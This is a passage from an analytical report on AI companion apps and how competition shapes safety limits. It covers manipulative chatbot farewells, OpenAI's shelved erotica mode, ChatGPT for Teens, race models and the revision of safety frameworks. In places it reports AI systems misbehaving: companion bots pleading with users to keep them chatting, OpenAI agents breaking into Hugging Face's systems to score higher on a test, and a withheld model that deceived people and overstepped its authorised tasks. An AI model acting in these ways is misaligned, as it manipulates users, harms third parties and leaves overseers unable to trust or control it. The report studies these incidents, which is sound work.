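De Freitas and colleagues attribute Flourish's result to its focus on wellbeing. Flourish is also a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time. The explanation is plausible, but one app is not enough to establish it, and the other results do not closely follow the apps' business models. Chai carries ads, as PolyBuzz and Talkie do, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. The study also cannot show that anyone at these companies designed the pleas. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose characters at random from the popular ones on display. If clingy characters hold people's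 attention, an app that promotes popular characters will promote clingy ones even if nobody decided that it should.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They paid 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, say goodbye, and then choose whether to leave or stay. Jessie replied to the goodbye with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. The last column below comes from a separate reading of 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply.

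| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | not measured |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 4% |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 33% |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 11% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 6% |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 21% |

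All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" makes the effect sound larger than it was, because even the most effective line added less than a minute and a half. Participants had met Jessie a quarter of an hour earlier and said goodbye because the experiment required it, so the results may not apply to someone leaving a companion they have talked to for two years.

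Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer, but curiosity and anger partly explained why they kept talking. Of the people who wrote back, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were replying out of politeness. A dashboard that counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say that they would quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the lines were needy or coercive. A company that relies on such lines is measuring the wrong thing, because it may lose customers for an extra minute of use. The hint of "one more thing" is harder to deal with because it was by far the most effective line and annoyed the fewest people. A company that dropped every tactic its customers resented might well keep it.

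### OpenAI's rule on erotica

OpenAI's limit on sexual content arose from a dispute over Replika, a companion app that was using OpenAI's language model in 2020. Many Replika users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought it too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

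At that time OpenAI had no mass-market chatbot, so the ban mainly affected other companies' products. By October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users and a target for more. Altman announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December, under the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He added that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that he had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. His post surprised his staff and came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing.

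The planned "adult mode" was limited to text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight members of the council warned against even this, after OpenAI had told them it would go ahead. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to gain access. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

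The engineers also had trouble with models that OpenAI had trained to avoid sexual material. When they added such material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI moved the launch from December to early 2026, postponed it again, and in late March shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment first, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions remained, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo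 para adultos* (2026) ("ChatGPT considers allowing an adult-content option").

OpenAI was prepared to offer an erotic chatbot despite its advisers' worries about users, but backed down after investors objected that the feature would not pay. The investors' objections may not have decided the matter, because OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and turning towards business customers, who have little use for such a chatbot. But if the feature would have earned little, OpenAI gave up little money by keeping the ban, and its decision is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit that cost it a tenth of its revenue.

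### Adult choice and foreseeable harm

The first argument for allowing erotica is that adults may lawfully read and write it. Most people would resent a word processor that blocked love scenes, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has no obvious authority to decide what they may fantasise about. A ban also does not end demand, and smaller companies that attract less scrutiny than OpenAI already sell AI-generated adult content.

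Opponents argue that OpenAI had good reason to expect harm. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's staff worried that adult mode would lead to compulsive use and increasingly extreme content, and would displace real relationships. A warning label would not help much, because people who become dependent on a chatbot seldom expect to.

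Much depends on whether an erotic chatbot is more like a book or a partner. Unlike a book, a chatbot can plead with its user to stay. Respecting adults' choices includes respecting their choice to stop, and most of the people who wrote back to Jessie were still trying to leave. Someone who values autonomy could therefore allow the sexual content and forbid the pleading. A ban on erotica alone would remove the explicit scenes but still allow the pleading, and people could still fall in love with a chatbot that never mentions sex.

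Companies have good reason to settle limits before launch, because tightening them after people have become attached hurts some of the people the limits are meant to protect. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which users described something like grief when Replika later removed its erotic role-play.

The argument for adult choice does not apply to children whom the system mistakes for adults. OpenAI relies mainly on software that estimates age from behaviour, which at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would have passed as adults. The Next Web reports an overall error rate of about 10%. OpenAI has said in response to such concerns that its system meets industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. It could set the software to classify more users as minors, but then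 more adults would have to prove their age and some would give up, so protecting minors has a commercial cost even when everyone agrees with the aim.

### Limits at Meta, xAI and Character.AI

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked internal document that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. The document allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. A US senator opened an investigation within days. Meta then began training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built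 a new version. By doing so, Meta gave up some engagement among the young users whom social media companies most want to keep.

In xAI's case, most of the people harmed were not users. The company had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals and offered a "spicy" setting for sexual images. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the images showed minors. TechSpot reports that the scandal brought threats of legal action and bans in some regions, which forced xAI to make changes. It first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also made it a paid feature. Days later it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The harm was an externality, since the man who requested a picture got what he wanted and the woman in it was harmed. His freedom as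 an adult does not justify that harm. A rule against such images also blocks little legitimate use, since the company can still allow sexual images of invented adults.

Character.AI made the largest commercial sacrifice relative to its size. Teenagers could hold open-ended conversations with millions of characters on its service, most of them created by users. In October 2025, under pressure from regulators and from families who were suing it, the company announced that it would end these conversations for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, but open-ended chat was the core of the product. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares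 Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits were also a burden, so it is unclear how much the age limit contributed.

All three companies changed course after outsiders exposed the harm. Unlike the other two rules, Character.AI's excludes a group of people instead of a kind of content. An exclusion is easier to state and check than a limit on emotional dependence, but it doesn't protect a vulnerable 19-year-old.

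### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI chose to adapt ChatGPT for teenagers rather than ban them. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) cites a 2025 study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that more than 70% of American teenagers have turned to AI chatbots for companionship. A ban would therefore have been unpopular with many of them, and would also have denied them help with schoolwork.

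OpenAI launched the teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT switches to it when users say they are in that age range or when its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version restricts material on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex, reminds users to take breaks, and encourages them to work through their homework instead of copying an answer. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts about serious risks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promises that the chatbot will keep romance out of its replies, avoid making teenagers emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or feels anything.

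On launch day, a *Business Insider* reporter posing as a 15-year-old quickly got around the homework protection. Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, recounts that the chatbot refused to write an 800-word essay on *The Crucible*, but after slight pushback it produced a 608-word "model essay" and eventually one of 776 words. OpenAI replied that the feature was only just rolling out.

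Common Sense Media's research arm ran a much larger test. It had already put ChatGPT through its standard assessment for teenagers in July and early August, so after the launch it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urges OpenAI to stop marketing it. The main findings were:

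- The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised.
- It missed more than one in four occasions when it should have directed a teenager to crisis support.
- Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations behind them.
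- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.
- The chatbot still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it as a person.

After the launch, some protections got worse and others improved only partly. The teen version of ChatGPT mostly dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to prolong a conversation, but it kept other phrases inviting users to stay, even during a crisis, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

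OpenAI disputes the results, arguing in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active on the accounts. This could explain the missing alerts, and why older accounts did produce them. The institute had interpreted the same pattern as a sign that alerts depend on a long history of worrying messages. Either way, a parent who links an account today may wrongly assume that the alerts already work. OpenAI's objection is less relevant to the missed crisis referrals, which should not depend on a parent's settings, and does not apply to the accounts that never switched.

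The institute accepts money from technology companies, including OpenAI, which if anything makes its harsh verdict more credible. But OpenAI changes its models often, so something other than the teen version may have caused the declines the institute measured between July and September. Testers working through a list of prompts may also write differently from teenagers in distress.

At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its age-estimation system, which now keeps checking for new signs that a user is under 18. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can confirm their age through an outside company.

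### Whether adults should have the safer version

Elgan, a technology columnist, regards the teen version as an admission of guilt. He argues that if OpenAI knows which features foster dependence and can switch them off for a 17-year-old, it could switch them off for everybody, and that it leaves them on only because attachment is profitable. Attached users pay for subscriptions, see more ads and are less likely to move to a rival.

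The usual reply is that adults and children warrant different limits. Teenagers' brains are still developing, and the law already restricts what they may buy, sign and watch. OpenAI says it wants to "treat teens like teens", the counterpart of its slogan about adults. However, not all of its rules depend on age. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI's October changes stop ChatGPT from giving teenagers practical information about weapons, but that the new limits on detail about past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".

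Elgan is too confident about what OpenAI can switch off. If the institute's tests are right, the chatbot still acts like a friend to teenagers after OpenAI told it not to. He also gives no evidence of how much money the adult settings bring in. OpenAI could estimate this by comparing how often 17-year-olds used ChatGPT before and after 18 August, but it has not published such a figure.

His argument is stronger for some of the protections than for others. Adults have a plausible claim to graphic fiction or a frank answer about drugs. It is much harder to see what freedom they would lose if a chatbot stopped implying that it had feelings, or stopped trying to keep them talking after they said goodbye. Some would miss the pretence of feelings, but a company could let them turn it on.

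Age is also a rough proxy for vulnerability. Suppose a chatbot's warmth, w, benefits a user by 4√w but also does harm of d × w, where d is how prone that user is to dependence. The net benefit is greatest when w = 4/d². A resilient person with d = 1 does best at a warmth of 4, for a net benefit of 4. Someone with d = 2 does best at a warmth of 1, for a net benefit of 2, and gets no net benefit at a warmth of 4. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why one setting cannot suit everyone, and why two settings divided at the age of 18 will give many people the wrong one. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, and most of those people are adults.

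OpenAI could offer the teen version's limits on emotional language to any adult who wants them, or make them the default and let adults opt out. The choice would matter because people who are growing dependent on a chatbot are unlikely to look for a setting that makes it less affectionate.

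## Competition and promises to delay a release

A company that makes its chatbot less affectionate may lose users to a rival with a warmer one. Safety testing also takes time that rivals can use to win customers. Even managers who want to finish their tests may release a model early because they expect another company to do so.

### Two companies and one release date

Suppose two companies have similar models ready and share a market worth 100. If they release at the same time, each gets 50. If only one of them delays to finish its safety tests, it keeps 30 and its rival takes 70. Releasing without full tests also risks an accident, with an expected cost of 5 to the company itself. Each company then faces these payoffs:

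| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | 50 | 30 |
| Company releases | 65 | 45 |

A company gets 15 more by releasing, whatever its rival does, so economists call releasing a dominant choice. Both companies therefore release and get 45 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this situation, the prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is greedy or reckless. A company that keeps a promise to finish testing loses 15 if its rival releases anyway, but if both keep the promise, each gets 5 more than if both had released.

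Releasing early adds 20 in market share in either column, so a company gains from it only while its own expected cost from an accident is below 20. Legal liability is one way to raise that cost. Costs that fall on others do not count towards it, so a company would still release early if an accident had an expected cost of 5 to itself and 200 to the public.

Releasing also stops being profitable if being first is worth less than the accident cost. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) concede in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that being first may be worth little. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and wait for regulation to become clearer, and some studies of other markets find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

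Companies also compete again at the next release. If each promises to delay for as long as the other does, and never again after a breach, a company that breaks the promise gains 15 now and loses 5 at every later release. Keeping the promise is better for it if it values each release at least three-quarters as much as the one before. This works only if each company can tell whether the other finished its tests, which outside evaluators could help check. It also works less well when progress is very fast, because a company that expects one release to decide the competition has little reason to care about later ones.

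### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the prize and the possible accident are both far larger. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

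Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that hates no one can still have high enmity if it is convinced that its rivals would misuse the technology.

Consider first the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If *n* teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The teams have no reason to change course when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

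s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the figure is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With µ = 2, which makes capability matter more, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

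| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge adds to the danger because teams can use it to judge when taking risks will benefit them. When every team knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead, and takes more as its lead grows. The pattern has exceptions. For instance, adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.

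Liability would do little to prevent corner-cutting in this race, because the winner already loses everything in a disaster and still cuts corners to avoid losing to a rival. The remedies in the model are less enmity, fewer teams or an agreement to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues add that keeping capabilities secret usually reduces the danger but can also destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

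It is a strong assumption that the race has a single finish line. AI companies have so far raced without one, releasing new models every few months, and a company that falls behind can catch up. Askell and colleagues argue that companies in a perpetual race still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small.

### When rivals can cooperate on safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by skipping trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think this is because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

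They identify five conditions that make companies more likely to be careful together, four of which correspond to payoffs in the two-company example:

- high trust, meaning that each company expects the others to be careful;
- a large shared upside, which is what each gets when both delay (50);
- low exposure, so that a company that delays alone does not lose much (it gets 30, so its exposure is high);
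- low advantage, so that releasing alone brings little extra (65, against 50 for waiting);
- a large shared downside, so that both do badly if both release (45, which isn't bad enough).

Trusting its rival to wait gives a company no reason to delay, because releasing earns it 15 more however likely the rival is to wait. Suppose customers punish a company for rushing when its rival has waited, and this costs the company 20. Releasing alone then earns 45 instead of 65, and a company does better to delay if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to delay too. Reassuring a competitor is therefore worthwhile only once something else has made early release less attractive.

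Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that companies can create such pressure on one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the tactic but doubts Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that this competition pushes rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to adopt better safety practices. He also suspects that some recruits praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised.

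Industries have sometimes regulated themselves. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice, and chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

Competition law is a further obstacle. Companies in a price war also can't easily stop on their own, but customers benefit, and the law exists partly to prevent companies from agreeing to end it. An agreement to release models later could look much like an agreement to charge more for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

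### What safety frameworks say about competitors

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before training or release continues. Such a framework could in principle serve as the promise needed in the two-company example. Two revisions to these frameworks show how the companies have dealt with the danger of being the only one to keep that promise.

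| Company and date | Earlier rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model that presents more than "medium risk" | High-risk models may go out with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready, whatever other developers do | Anthropic keeps its own plans regardless of rivals, but follows its stricter recommendations for the industry only when it is confident that other developers do |

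OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to the clause on competitors, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Critics saw the clause as encouraging companies to race. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who said that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the companies' decisions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. The same update ended pre-release assessments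 of whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, leaving this risk to usage rules and monitoring. One researcher outside OpenAI defended that change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release.

A clause of this kind can have two opposite effects. A competitor gains less by being reckless if it knows that its recklessness will release OpenAI from restraint, just as the threat to end the truce protects the truce in the repeated game. But the clause also permits each company to follow whichever rival is least careful. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the companies can agree on what counts as "comparable safeguards", and each has an interest in judging the other's safeguards inadequate.

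Anthropic changed its framework more openly. Under the first version, in 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's goals for its own safety work are now public targets instead of hard commitments, and it will grade itself against them.

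Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, and those results did not prove that they could help anyone build a weapon. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. American politics had turned against regulation. A company acting alone might also be unable to provide some of the strictest protections. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

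Under the old policy, Anthropic met the requirements of its third safety level in 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, which supports Amodei's idea that good practice spreads. These results also fit the model in which a young company limits flattery, since the promise was easiest to keep when it required little sacrifice.

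Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word, and that some now trust no laboratory's safety commitments. By Askell and colleagues' reasoning, this loss of trust is harmful because companies that cannot believe one another's promises have less reason to keep their own.

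Anthropic's argument may still be right. In the two-company example, an unconditional promise to delay gives the rival no reason to delay, since it gets 65 by releasing and 50 by waiting. A conditional promise at least offers the rival something in exchange for delaying. But the public-spirited and commercial reasons for keeping up with rivals lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which one motivated the company. Any developer that considers itself the most responsible can also use the argument, and several may do so at once. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a low opinion of its rivals makes a team cut its precautions.

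### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking for help in slowing down, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Critics replied that the industry wanted the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. In the two-company example, each company prefers a halt by both to a race but would rather race than halt alone, so someone could reasonably sign the statement and keep working at one of the companies.

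While trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, citing the incident and AI's growing part in building its successors. He proposed evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other steps required others to agree.

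Financial incentives discourage companies from delaying releases. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic need steadily better models to justify their valuations. President Trump has also said he won't slow AI down.

### Two limits that held

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the launch was planned for October, and that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November,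 so its customers waited only weeks longer than planned.

The decision had a financial cost for OpenAI, which was losing money and had already paid to train the model. But the faults were also a commercial problem, because a business that lets an agent into its files does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had good reason to raise its estimate of what another accident would cost. In the example, this corresponds to the private accident cost rising from 5 towards 20 or more, at which point a company delays out of self-interest.

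Anthropic's delay came two months later and is harder to explain in this way. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the purpose is better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects.

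Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models the course of AI development, think the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and considers it slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the postponed run with better methods than it would have had in November.

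They expect more from another step that Anthropic announced at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

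*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reached similar results for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The estimated delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the lower speed to 85.

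A six-week delay can be a large sacrifice for Anthropic and still be a small benefit to everyone else. Amodei compares the delay with his company's lead over its rivals, while Lifland compares it with the time left before AI becomes dangerous. If both are roughly right, a company that delays alone sacrifices a lot for very little safety, which is the main reason for wanting all AI companies to slow down together.

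It's uncertain how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another considered the staff transfers a real sacrifice. Investors did not appear alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. A single morning's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but the price would more likely have fallen if shareholders had expected the delay to lose Anthropic the lead.

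### Whether the race account survives

OpenAI held back a finished model and Anthropic postponed an expensive one even though each had close rivals, so competition does not make restraint impossible. Neither Askell and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues claim that it does. They argue that companies will take less care than they would without rivals, and they allow for more care when accidents become more damaging or the leader has a comfortable lead.

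Both exceptions fit the facts fairly well. OpenAI acted after an embarrassing breach. Anthropic was ahead, and even a critic of Amodei describes his company as winning the race (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). OpenAI's delay had also made waiting less risky for Anthropic. Neither case is the harder test, in which a company that is falling behind keeps a costly limit and loses customers to a less careful rival.

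However, the models leave out people's motives, which probably mattered. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit to study a bad case, and they warn that this view can be self-fulfilling. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

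Anthropic's revised policy did not require the delay. Choosing to delay anyway reflects well on the people in charge, but it gives other companies little to rely on. After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Adler, who now runs a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival deciding whether to wait needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and it cannot learn that from a voluntary delay that was announced after it began.

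### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about AI in order to advertise it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published by the blogger Scott Alexander in October 2026, tries to refute this charge and distinguishes three versions of it. The companies may be boasting, since a warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is also capable enough to do a customer's paperwork. They may be drawing attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. Or they may want regulation that only large companies can satisfy, which is known as regulatory capture and is the most popular version.

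He first replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, runs an AI company and says he is not worried.

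Alexander also argues that the executives held these views before they had anything to gain from them. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race in which safety would slip. Alexander adds that frightening the public about one's own product would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

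This is a good answer to the accusation that the companies invented the danger, but a less complete answer to the suspicion that they use it commercially. Amodei can have believed something since 2013 and still run a company that benefits when he says it. Even if he is sincere, commercial interests could still affect when Anthropic speaks, which remedies it favours and how it compares itself with its rivals. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

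Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is real. He objects that the industry should not police itself, and that the company calling for a slower race is the one in front. If two companies hold 60% and 40% of a market and a rule slows both equally, the leader keeps its 60% for longer, and the follower loses time in which it might have caught up. The rule may be excellent for the public, but the leader's support for it is weak evidence that the leader is willing to make sacrifices.

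The details of what a company supports are more informative. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, a request it would have no reason to make if it wanted to keep small competitors out. Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government. These positions expose Anthropic to costs and count against the regulatory-capture theory.

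Anthropic's preferred way to slow AI down is easier to reconcile with its interests. Amodei would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project would instead cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A company that believes it leads in safety can expect to meet Amodei's safety requirements more easily than its rivals, whereas a cap would limit it however good its safety work was. Amodei may prefer thresholds because he thinks they would work better, but Anthropic would give stronger evidence of its motives if it supported a rule that made it lose its lead.

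## Refusing military and surveillance uses

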